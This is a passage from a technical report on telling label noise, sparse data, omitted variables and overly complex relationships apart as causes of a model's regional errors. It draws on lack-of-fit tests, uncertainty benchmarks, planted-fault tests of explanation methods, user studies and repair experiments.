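Here *j(i)* is a near neighbour of point *i*, chosen so that each point is the neighbour of exactly one other. The factor of 2 is needed because the difference between two independent outcomes has twice the variance of a single outcome. Pairing the first flat with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives differences of 73, 86, 2 and 89, and an estimate of about 2,580. This estimate is rough even if prices are random, and it is completely wrong if they follow the wave.

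With a Lipschitz function and bounded outcomes, Devroye and colleagues could prove how fast the error of this estimate shrinks. They did the same for another method, which fits a model to half the data and measures its squared error on the other half. The table shows how many times more data each method needs to halve the guaranteed limit on its error:

| Number of features | Fitting on half the data | Comparing neighbours |
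|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 64 | 32 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 1,024 |

Smoothness therefore helps much less when there are many features. For classification, *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) also assumes Lipschitz continuity and proves a rate of about *n*^−1/4, so halving the limit takes roughly 16 times as much data.

In simulations, *Bayes Error Rate Estimation* (2025) found that keeping the 95 per cent confidence range of the estimate below 5 per cent took at least 1,000 cases per class, and 2,500 per class with only four features. Few weak regions contain that many cases.

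### Noise depends on which features are recorded

Recording an omitted variable removed the noise in the earlier example of the rotten roof, and it can also reveal a complex relationship. If the table lists only the name of the street and not each flat's position, the sine wave counts as noise with a variance of 1,250. Once the table includes the position, the wave accounts for all of that variance.

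It can be hard to find out which variable is missing. Devroye and colleagues give an example with three correlated features, *X₁*, *X₂* and *X₃*, and an outcome that equals 2*X₁* + 2.5*X₂* + *X₃* exactly. The noise depends on which features the analyst records:

| Recorded features | Noise |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| *X₁* | 0.69 |
| *X₂* | 0.59 |
| *X₃* | 0.19 |
| *X₁* and *X₂* | 0.04 |
| *X₁* and *X₃* | 0.13 |
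| *X₂* and *X₃* | 0.16 |
| All three | 0 |

*X₁* and *X₂* are the least useful features on their own but the most useful pair. An analyst who tests candidate variables one at a time could therefore reject the ones that would remove most of the noise.

### Repeated measurements and the lack-of-fit test

Repeated measurements at the same input can separate label noise from a complex relationship without assuming that the relationship is smooth. If the outcomes differ, no function of the recorded features can explain the difference. If the outcomes match one another but not the model's prediction, the model is wrong at that input.

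The classical lack-of-fit test uses this idea. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to the prices of twelve flats, three of each size:

| Floor area (m²) | Prices (in units of 10,000) | Mean price | Price on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12, 13, 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 60 | 12, 13, 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 80 | 14, 15, 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 100 | 18, 19, 20 | 19 | 18 |

The squared distances from the line add up to 20. Of this total, 8 comes from differences between flats of the same size, which statisticians call pure error. The other 12 comes from the gap between each mean and the line, which is the lack of fit. For *n* measurements at *c* different input values, the test statistic is

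$$F=\frac{\text{lack of fit}/(c-2)}{\text{pure error}/(n-c)}=\frac{12/2}{8/8}=6$$

The 2 subtracted from *c* is the number of parameters in the line (slope and intercept). If the true relationship is a straight line and the noise is normal with equal variance everywhere, *F* exceeds 4.46 only 5 per cent of the time, so here the analyst concludes that the line is too simple.

Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates*, part of an online statistics course, explains why the ratio works. The denominator estimates the noise variance *σ²* whether or not the line is right. The average value of the numerator is

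$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sum_i n_i\,(\mu_i-\text{line}_i)^2}{c-2}$$

where *μᵢ* is the true mean at the *i*-th input value and *nᵢ* is the number of measurements there. The second term is zero if the means lie on a line, so *F* should then be close to 1.

The course's example fits a line to invented data from 11 bank branches, predicting the number of new accounts from the minimum deposit required. The branches had six different minimum deposits. The squared errors around the line totalled 14,742, of which only 1,148 was pure error. *F* was 14.8, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large only 0.6 per cent of the time.

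The test has limited power when repeats are few or noisy. If the pure error in the example of twelve flats were 32 instead of 8, *F* would be 1.5, and the test would miss the same curve. Penn State's *Decomposing The Error When There Are Replicates* says that the test is impossible if every input is unique and that it typically needs quite a few repeats to detect anything. Repeats also become rarer as the number of features grows. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, says that analysts can usually run the test on the data they used to fit the model, if those data contain repeats.

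The formula's parameter count makes little sense for a neural network, but an analyst can still estimate the noise from repeats and compare it with the model's error on new cases. In regions N and C of the earlier invented example, noise and squared bias together made up 0.26 of the error. Repeats would give a noise of about 0.25 in N and 0.04 in C, showing that this part of the error is mostly noise in N and mostly squared bias in C. If the noise is normal, 50 pairs of repeats are enough to estimate its variance to within about 20 per cent, whatever the number of features.

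Having two clerks independently record the same sale measures only recording errors, while comparing two homes with the same recorded features also measures the effect of omitted variables. Suppose half the average squared difference is 0.05 for two records of the same sale and 0.25 for two such homes. Recording errors then account for 0.05 of the noise variance and omitted variables for the other 0.20. Neither comparison reveals a mistake that all the records share.

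### When annotators disagree

When people assign the labels, having another person label the same example is equivalent to repeating a measurement. If several annotators agree on an image but the model misclassifies it, label noise is an unlikely explanation unless they all made the same mistake. If they disagree, the image may be ambiguous, or some of them may be wrong.

The amount of disagreement alone cannot separate these possibilities. When nine annotators label an animal a dog and one labels it a cat, the tenth may have pressed the wrong key or may have seen something that really does suggest a cat. Several checks can help:

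- **Ask the same people again.** Slips rarely recur, so an annotator who gives the same minority answer twice probably has a reason for it.
- **Look at who disagrees.** If one annotator causes most of the disagreement, including on easy images, that person is probably careless or has misunderstood the instructions.
- **Provide more information.** If everyone agrees after seeing the image at full resolution, the smaller version lacked information that determines the label.
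- **Ask experts to discuss the case.** If they still disagree after comparing their reasons, the image is ambiguous or the classes are poorly defined.

If two annotators choose between two classes and each independently mislabels 5 per cent of clear images through slips, they will disagree on 9.5 per cent of those images. A disagreement rate of 40 per cent in one region would suggest that the images there are ambiguous, or that these annotators find them much harder.

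### Testing estimates on images with several labels

Researchers can also use repeated labels to test methods meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos. They treated the disagreement among annotators about each image as its true aleatoric uncertainty.

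Twelve of the methods produce a range of plausible predictions for each image, for example by training an ensemble. A standard formula then splits the total uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\text{average of }H(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

*H* is the entropy, *p* is one model's prediction and *p̄* is the average prediction. If two models both give a cat a probability of 0.5, the formula counts all of the uncertainty (one bit) as aleatoric. If one model is certain of a cat and the other is certain of a dog, the average is still 0.5, but the formula counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic.

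In practice, the two parts were strongly correlated. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. An analyst who used these scores to choose between relabelling and collecting data would therefore get much the same list of images for both.

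For nearly all the methods tested on ImageNet, the rank correlation between their scores and the annotators' disagreement was only 0.37 to 0.46. The exception, a method that measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, gave scores unrelated to disagreement. It was, however, the best at detecting artificially corrupted images, which served as the test of epistemic uncertainty. Its score also had a correlation of just 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty, and Mucsányi and colleagues see such pairs of estimates as promising. But the distance method had used corruptions of the same severity in its training, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

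### Testing estimates on data with known noise

Detecting corrupted images is only an indirect test of epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, instead built datasets in which they could calculate both kinds of uncertainty. They kept the inputs of 13 real tables, with subjects such as wine, concrete and bike rentals, and replaced the outcomes with the values of a known random function plus known noise. The design combined:

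- three families of functions, drawn from Gaussian processes (a standard way to generate random functions), sums of decision trees, and small neural networks;
- four noise patterns, in which the noise was constant, rose smoothly, peaked in two regions or jumped at a boundary;
- two kinds of coverage, with training points either spread evenly or missing from the outermost fifth of the input space.

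This gave 312 tasks, each of which they repeated ten times. Noise made up between 17 and 30 per cent of the outcomes' variance.

Since they knew how each function had been generated, Wizgall and colleagues could work out which functions remained plausible after seeing the training data. They divided the expected squared error at an input *x* into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sigma_\varepsilon^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\sigma_f^2(x)}_{\text{spread of plausible functions}}+\underbrace{\big(\hat y(x)-m(x)\big)^2}_{\text{error of the fitted model}}$$

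Here *m(x)* is the average of the plausible functions. The second part is large where data are sparse, and the third is large where the model fits the data badly. Together they make up the epistemic uncertainty.

Across the 17 methods in the main comparison, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. VLGP and SNGP-Het came closest to estimating both well, though the comparison had no threshold for success. VLGP fits one Gaussian process to the outcome and another to the size of the noise. SNGP-Het is a neural network with a constraint that helps keep different inputs apart in its internal representation, and a separate output for the noise. The ranking of the methods was similar across datasets, noise patterns and families of functions.

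Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether each method's two estimates were more strongly correlated than the true values. In the table, an excess of zero means that the correlation was right:

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, counting only the spread of plausible functions as epistemic | Excess, also counting the error of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
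| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Evidential neural network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| NGBoost-NIG | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The last two methods train a single model to output both uncertainties directly. NGBoost-NIG, which uses boosted decision trees, ranked cases almost identically for both, so it did not separate them. The better methods were much less entangled than Mucsányi and colleagues' results suggest, at least on the narrower definition. But a low excess doesn't make an estimate accurate. The ensemble had a lower excess than VLGP, although VLGP's estimates were closer to the truth.

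The difference between the last two columns matters most for telling noise from complexity. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty. The methods therefore tend to miss error caused by a model being too simple.

A test with wine supports the criticism of indirect tests. The researchers trained the methods on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could identify red ones. VLGP and SNGP-Het both reached an AUROC of about 0.98, but so did distance from the training data alone. When the red and white wines were equally far from the training data, VLGP and SNGP-Het fell to 0.53 and 0.55, and the ensemble did best with 0.67. The ranking of methods thus depended on whether the red wines were farther from the training data than the white ones.

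The theorem still applies to the two leading methods, despite their success. Both start from a noise estimate based on the differences between nearest neighbours, much like Devroye and colleagues' formula, so they rely on some smoothness. Many of the test functions were smooth, and Wizgall and colleagues warn that their small neural networks may have favoured smoother functions than larger networks would. The benchmark also covers only numerical outcomes, and rank correlations measure how well a method orders cases, not how much of a region's error is noise.

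### Keeping several explanations open

When the data do not identify the cause, an analyst can keep a list of possible causes and look for an observation that would separate them. Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, propose a procedure of this kind. They imagine a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate overall but keeps making errors in one small subgroup, even after retraining. They consider four hypotheses:

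- The subgroup's labels are noisier, or someone measured them differently.
- The subgroup has shifted in a way that the training data don't represent.
- An omitted variable explains the errors.
- The model's internal representation merges cases that it needs to keep apart.

They call the next step a probe, which is an observation or experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results. Here they suggest obtaining independently verified labels, measuring the missing variable, and comparing the current representation with a richer one on the same held-out cases. If the errors remain after the first two checks but disappear with the richer representation, that supports the fourth hypothesis.

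A probe is weak if all the hypotheses predict the same result. Retraining with another random seed is a weak probe here, because the errors should persist under all four hypotheses. Forgetting times are a weak probe for telling wrong labels from omitted variables, because a network may quickly forget examples of both kinds.

In Raynal and colleagues' second example, a model's errors increase after someone replaces a sensor. The fault is in the measurements, and recalibrating the sensor removes the error pattern. Changing the model would have been a mistake, even though the pattern looks systematic, as if the model had stopped capturing the relationship.

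Both examples are thought experiments, and the paper reports no tests of the procedure. It proposes a benchmark for comparing the procedure with standard diagnostics and lists results that would count against the procedure, such as probes that work no better than a general request for more data. The procedure allows the verdict "non-determined", which is right for the eight flats until someone sells another flat at one of the same addresses.

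## Tests of explanations on known faults and with human users

In real data, nobody knows for certain why a model fails in a region, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has led an analyst to the right cause. Researchers therefore plant faults in the data or the model and check whether explanations reveal them. Some also show the explanations to people, who may miss the signs of a fault or misinterpret them.

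### Four planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, divide faults into those in the training data, those in the model and those in the test inputs. They planted four, two of them in the training data:

- They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs.
- They flipped 10 per cent of the training labels in a bird-and-dog dataset with ordinary backgrounds.
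- They replaced the weights of a trained photo classifier with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the first.
- They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on general photos.

They then applied about 15 attribution methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The researchers also tried LIME and SHAP. A third group works backward from the output layer by layer, using a modified gradient calculation. They compared heat maps using a structural similarity index, which scores how alike two images look (1 means identical), and the rank correlation between the pixels' importance scores.

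The heat maps revealed the misleading backgrounds. The network had clearly learned these backgrounds, because it put 97 per cent of pictures of empty sky and bamboo in the class associated with the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, the similarity to an ideal map that gives all the importance to the background was between 0.44 and 0.70. For the other two, it was below 0.08. Against a more lenient ideal map, which takes into account how each method explains the background alone, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

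The methods did much worse with wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps for the same training image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with a wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an analyst looking at the map from the second network would have little reason to suspect the label.

When the weights in the higher layers were randomized, several methods in the third group produced nearly the same map as before. The clothing pictures showed that visual inspection can be unreliable. With the plain gradient method, the maps from a clothing network and a digit network had a similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001.

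### Why the map of a mislabelled image can look normal

An attribution of a prediction depends on the model and the input, but not on the recorded outcome. Suppose a model starts from an average price of 200,000, adds 60,000 for a house's floor area and 40,000 for its location, and predicts 300,000. If the house sold for 300,000 but a clerk entered 150,000, the contributions are still 60,000 and 40,000. Training on the false record would change the model, but only slightly if the training data include thousands of other houses. An attribution of the loss uses the recorded price, so it would show that the prediction and the record disagree, but not which is wrong.

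In the bird-and-dog test, the network probably never learned many of the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2 per cent, so if it classified all the correctly labelled images as recorded, it matched only about a third of the wrong labels. For the rest, it predicted "dog" for a picture of a dog, and the map highlighted the dog. Even if a network memorises the label "bird" for a picture of a dog, its prediction still depends on the dog. With only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so a map that shows the strength of the evidence but not its direction can look the same whichever class the network predicts.

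Self-influence, a training point's influence on itself, does use the label. In an additional test with 50 examples, Adebayo and colleagues had to check an average of 11 per cent of the training set to find mislabelled images with self-influence. They call the result promising but say it needs much more testing.

### What people did with the heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 per cent reported experience with machine learning. The participants saw photos of dogs, the model's breed predictions, and heat maps from one of three gradient methods. They then said whether the model was ready for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons.

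Participants firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, giving them median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. The researchers had randomised every training label for this test, so the predictions alone showed that the model was useless, without a heat map. Predictions were also the main reason participants rejected models with a randomised top layer and models applied to breeds absent from their training data.

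The misleading background was a better test of the heat maps, because the test photos had the same backgrounds as the training photos, so the predictions gave little sign of the fault. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected. The maps apparently raised doubts about the model, but some participants still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on heat maps in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

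The question was whether to sell the model, so the study did not measure whether anyone could name the fault. It also had no group that saw predictions without heat maps. A second study, reported by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added such a group. It had 200 participants and told only some of them that the model might rely on a misleading signal. Besides heat maps, it tested lists of influential training images and a method called TCAV, which scores how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", affects a class. The table shows the median ratings:

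| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the three explanations led people to reject the faulty model, though all lowered its rating to the middle of the scale. The influential images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they didn't help people tell the two models apart. Only people who were warned and saw the concept scores rejected the faulty model.

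### A visible fault that someone already suspects

The 2022 paper also measured the explanations directly. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs, the researchers added a signal (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class.

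On hand X-rays with the tag, heat maps from the faulty model had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Heat maps from a normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. All the heat-map methods did poorly at revealing the blur, and so did TCAV, even when the researchers explicitly tested for blur.

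Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible fault that the analyst already suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults of this kind. It evaluates explanations by comparing those from models with and without the fault, but an analyst usually has no sound version of the model for comparison.

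An analyst can see the effect of a data fault in an attribution without recognising it, as a case with tabular data shows. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) studies models that predict whether students will answer the next question correctly. In one dataset, duplicated rows had leaked the answer into a feature that measures recent accuracy. This feature had the largest attribution of the 13 features, at 1.384, and the researchers first treated the ranking as a finding about learning. After they rebuilt the data, its attribution fell to 0.213 and its rank to fifth. They withdrew the finding and any advice on spaced review that relied on it. The original attribution probably reflected what the model used, but it did not show that the feature was contaminated.

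### Naming where a model fails

It should be easier to say where a model fails than why, because anyone can check the answer by measuring accuracy on new cases. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can say where. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and studied the errors it made naturally. Domino and another slice-finding method, PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices of photos in which the model often missed an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. As a baseline, the researchers made 20 more slices by picking missed objects at random.

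Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, with 20 photos per slice. For each slice, they described the group of photos on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for other photos that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the same object. They found enough photos to test 136 of the hypotheses.

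| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| All | 51% | – |

Only Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. People who saw random errors were right about a third of the time, so a tool that produces some correct hypotheses may not add much.

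Slices that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60 per cent were correct, about the same as for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that errors are overrepresented in the photos these methods select from a group. Suppose a model misses 30 per cent of all giraffes, including 30 of 100 that stand behind trees. A method that looks for similar photos with many errors could fill a slice with 20 of those 30, and a user would wrongly conclude that trees are the problem.

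Three students described each slice. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25 per cent of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all different for 30 per cent. Fewer hypotheses counted as correct when the researchers compared each group with all photos of the object instead of typical ones, although the main conclusions held. For example, the model found broccoli in 88 per cent of typical broccoli photos but in only 58 per cent of all photos containing broccoli.

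None of the students had to explain the errors. "Broccoli on pizza" could correctly describe a weak region whether such photos are rare in the training data, annotators often overlook the broccoli, or melted cheese makes it hard to recognise. Only the first of these causes is a reason to collect more photos of the same kind.

Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, interviewed seven computer-vision engineers at a technology company and found that they seldom validate their hypotheses about where a model fails before changing the model, the data or the metrics. One engineer described a food detector that did badly on burgers, but the burger photos also contained fries and bread, and it was unclear whether either caused the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) stresses that an analyst who uses a model's errors to propose an explanation must validate it in a separate step.

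### When a language model writes the diagnosis

The *VibE* software groups similar errors and has GPT-4 summarise each group and propose possible causes, which users can investigate. Yuan and colleagues evaluated it with three case studies and interviews with experts, but did not plant faults, so they could not measure how often the proposed causes were right. The evaluation of *HiBug2* (2025), another tool for finding and describing weak slices, also did not report whether the tool led users to correct diagnoses, although all four participants preferred it to its predecessor on every criterion.

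A much larger test suggests that language models can judge whether an answer is wrong far more reliably than why. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 inspected 2,316 solutions to maths problems by 12 models in 11 languages. The main diagnosis of interest was that the model solving the problem had noticed a necessary part of it and then dropped or misused that part. Native speakers also judged 179 of the solutions. Their agreement with Claude, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.93 on whether the answer was correct but only 0.09 on whether this diagnosis applied.

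A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on the cases that both could decide, so the diagnosis was not too vague to judge. When the inspector received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the different instructions, not from the language model's limitations. But agreement between judges doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, and nobody had planted the errors, so there was no known cause to check it against.

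Half of the failures showed signs of more than one type of error. The software assigned each failure to the first type whose test it met, and reversing the order of two tests changed the most common diagnosis for 11 of the 12 models.

Beesetty also found faulty test data that looked like a weakness of the models. The Bengali and Chinese translations of some problems lacked a clause that the reference answer depended on. Models solved these problems as written, and the inspector attributed the mismatch to bad reasoning. In the group with this defect, it gave this diagnosis 4.18 times as often as native speakers did, compared with 1.17 times elsewhere. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which charts the errors of 83 language models on 35 datasets, warns that noise in a dataset can be mistaken for weak reasoning.

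Neighbouring fields have tests in which the cause of the fault is known. *DataTrace* (2026) asks language-model agents to find the root cause of faults in data pipelines, the programs that move and transform data. Across seven models, an average of 18 per cent of the correct diagnoses were not supported by evidence the agent had collected. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 attempts to diagnose faults in software made up of many connected services. Agents that found the right location often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread, so a correct location is weak evidence of a correct explanation here too.

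Newer studies have rarely tested the findings of 2020 and 2022 directly, and have not overturned them. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants looked for two known faults in an image model and could strengthen or weaken its internal components to correct them. One fault was a typographic attack, in which written words in a picture mislead the model. All participants corrected both faults, but one fixed the typographic attack after four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the responsible component. The tasks may have been too easy to show how much the explanations helped. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still describes the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed.

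### What the tests leave out

Defenders of feature attributions can reply that these studies tested the wrong use of them. Adebayo and colleagues used images, explained individual predictions and asked people to judge heat maps by eye. An analyst with a table of house sales would have named features and could attribute the loss instead of the prediction. The analyst could also average the attributions over a whole region, which would partly cancel out random differences between single cases.

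In one relevant test, loss attributions revealed body weights that researchers had converted from kilograms to pounds, but those researchers knew which feature they had altered. None of the studies with human users described here gave people loss attributions for a region where the model is inaccurate and asked them to name the cause. Averaging the attributions also wouldn't distinguish a district full of false records from one full of rotten roofs.

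Of the three causes, label noise has had the most direct test, because Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with and without a wrong label. Their experiment covered only randomly flipped labels in a two-class problem, and their human participants saw only models trained on completely random labels.

The evidence on sparse sampling is less direct. The benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues built for Domino includes rare subgroups making up 1 to 10 per cent of a class, as well as subgroups with up to 30 per cent wrong labels. Its creators know the cause in every setting, but they score methods only on finding and naming the subgroup, so a method can get a perfect score without distinguishing rarity from label noise. Planting a fault also does not guarantee a weak region. Yu and colleagues checked the benchmark's 886 publicly available settings and found that models did better than average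 on a number of the planted subgroups.

The concept-based method of Konforti and colleagues comes closest to identifying sparse sampling as the cause, because it can find rare combinations of correctly recognised concepts. For example, in a set of portraits, blond men without a big nose made up about 1.5 per cent of the men, while blond women without a big nose made up about 22 per cent of the women. Konforti and colleagues gave examples of this signal but did not measure how often it leads to the right diagnosis.

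Zhou and colleagues ran the closest test for complex relationships. They deliberately made models too inflexible and had a decision tree diagnose the errors from neighbouring points. The test did not involve feature attributions or human users. The heat-map studies and the Domino benchmark did not plant a relationship too complex for the model to fit, so they provide no evidence on whether people would recognise one from an explanation.

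## Whether the diagnosis predicts which repair works

Some researchers hold that the only way to establish a cause is to intervene by changing one thing and seeing whether the error changes. On this view, an explanation supplies a hypothesis and the repair tests it. The engineers Yuan and colleagues interviewed already work roughly this way, making a change and then checking whether performance improves.

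### What each cause predicts

Each cause has a matching repair, and the effect of each repair on the error should depend on the cause. The table assumes that new points are as noisy as the old ones and that rechecking covers both training and test outcomes.

| Repair | Sparse sampling | Label noise | Omitted variable | Complex relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add training points in the region | Large fall | Small fall | Small fall | Small fall with a rigid model, perhaps large with a flexible one |
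| Recheck or remeasure outcomes | Little change | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Record the missing feature | Little change or a rise | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| Use a more flexible model | Often a rise | Little change or a rise | Little change or a rise | Large fall, given enough data |

The invented three-region example at the start of the report follows this pattern. Cost also matters when choosing a repair. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model trained in West Virginia without data on people's education and then applied in Maryland. Much of its drop in performance came from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, which can indicate an omitted variable. Recording more features often costs less than collecting enough data from the new state.

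### Why one result can mislead

Suppose a model is wrong about 30 per cent of farmhouses, and the error falls to 20 per cent after an analyst buys data on 50 more farmhouse sales. Sparse sampling may have caused the original error, but there are other possible explanations. The new sales may have come from an agency with better records, or the relationship may be complex and the extra examples may have helped a flexible model fit it. The analyst may also have picked farmhouses because chance had raised their measured error. Testing the old and new models on the same fresh cases rules out only the last explanation.

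A failed repair can also mislead, because it doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested whether deleting suspicious training labels improves a model that predicts which apps will disappear from Google's store. Three detection methods agreed on 7,598 suspects among 870,514 apps. Deleting these lowered the AUROC by 0.0003, and no variant of the repair improved it. Some of the labels may still have been wrong. The suspects made up less than 1 per cent of the data, and they included difficult cases that the model needed. The test labels also remained noisy, which could have hidden an improvement.

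### Testing rival causes of one gap

Research on chest X-rays shows how a series of interventions can narrow down the cause. Models that diagnose disease from these images often do better for one sex. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models on data with 0, 50 or 100 per cent women. In one dataset, the models diagnosed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men whatever the mix, so a shortage of women in the training data could not be the whole explanation. To test whether the cause was breast tissue obscuring the lungs, they cropped the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained.

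Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) then used a slice-finding method in *Slicing Through Bias*, and it pointed to chest drains. A drain is the standard treatment for pneumothorax, and the model was more confident that a patient had the disease when a drain was visible. Among patients without pneumothorax in a second dataset, 23.0 per cent of men and 14.7 per cent of women had a drain. When the researchers balanced the test set so that equal shares of men and women had drains, the performance gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant.

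This is good evidence about the cause, but only 972 cases in that dataset had drain labels, so a smaller gap could have gone unnoticed. The intervention changed only the test set, so it does not show which repair would make the model more accurate.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested repairs in an artificial version of this situation, using digits, X-rays, faces and online comments. A misleading feature agreed with the outcome for 95 per cent of one group's training cases and 80 per cent of the other's, but was unrelated to the outcome in the test data. The table shows the average results of two methods that give some groups more weight in training:

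| Groups used for reweighting | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| The two groups that show the gap | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Combinations of misleading feature and outcome | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Combinations of group, feature and outcome | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Giving the two groups equal weight leaves the 95 and 80 per cent figures unchanged, so the model still learns to rely on the misleading feature. Across 16 combinations of dataset and method, including two that change the model instead of the weights, repairs based on the groups that showed the gap reduced overall performance in 10. Knowing which group had the higher error was therefore not enough to choose a repair.

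### Diagnosing a vision model with designed images

With computer-generated images, a researcher can change one factor at a time. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, uses this to choose between two diagnoses. The method varies factors such as orientation or lighting, records the model's loss on each image and applies two tests to each factor:

- **The coverage test** checks whether performance drops at values of the factor that were rare or absent in training. A positive result corresponds to sparse sampling, and the repair is to add varied images with those values.
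- **The shortcut test** checks whether the loss depends on a factor that should be irrelevant to the task. It uses the statistic *F*, which divides the variation in loss between values of the factor by the variation within them. The repair is to add pairs of images that differ only in this factor, with a penalty if the model represents the two differently.

If both tests are positive, coverage takes priority, and the method prescribes the first repair.

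In the main experiment, a network had to recognise squares, ellipses and hearts. Sarkar introduced two faults into its 30,000 training images. Each shape always appeared in its own third of the picture, so horizontal position was enough to identify it, and only 5 of the 40 possible orientations occurred. The diagnosis identified both faults. Orientation had an *F* of 45.9 and the largest drop in performance at unseen values, while horizontal position had an *F* of 2.1.

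However, size had an *F* of 5.8, and vertical position was also statistically significant. Both are irrelevant to the shape, so by the stated rule they should have counted as gaps too. Sarkar's table lists neither as a gap, and the repairs targeted only the two planted faults. An analyst who didn't know what was planted would have had at least one extra fault to repair.

Sarkar then added 3,000 images to the training data, of which 2,000 had new orientations and 1,000 formed pairs that differed in horizontal position. The comparisons used the same number of images:

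| Images added | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted images, with the penalty | 75.1% |
| Targeted images, without the penalty | 79.0% |
| Random images from the full balanced dataset | 82.4% |
| Images that vary the irrelevant factors broadly | 85.1% |

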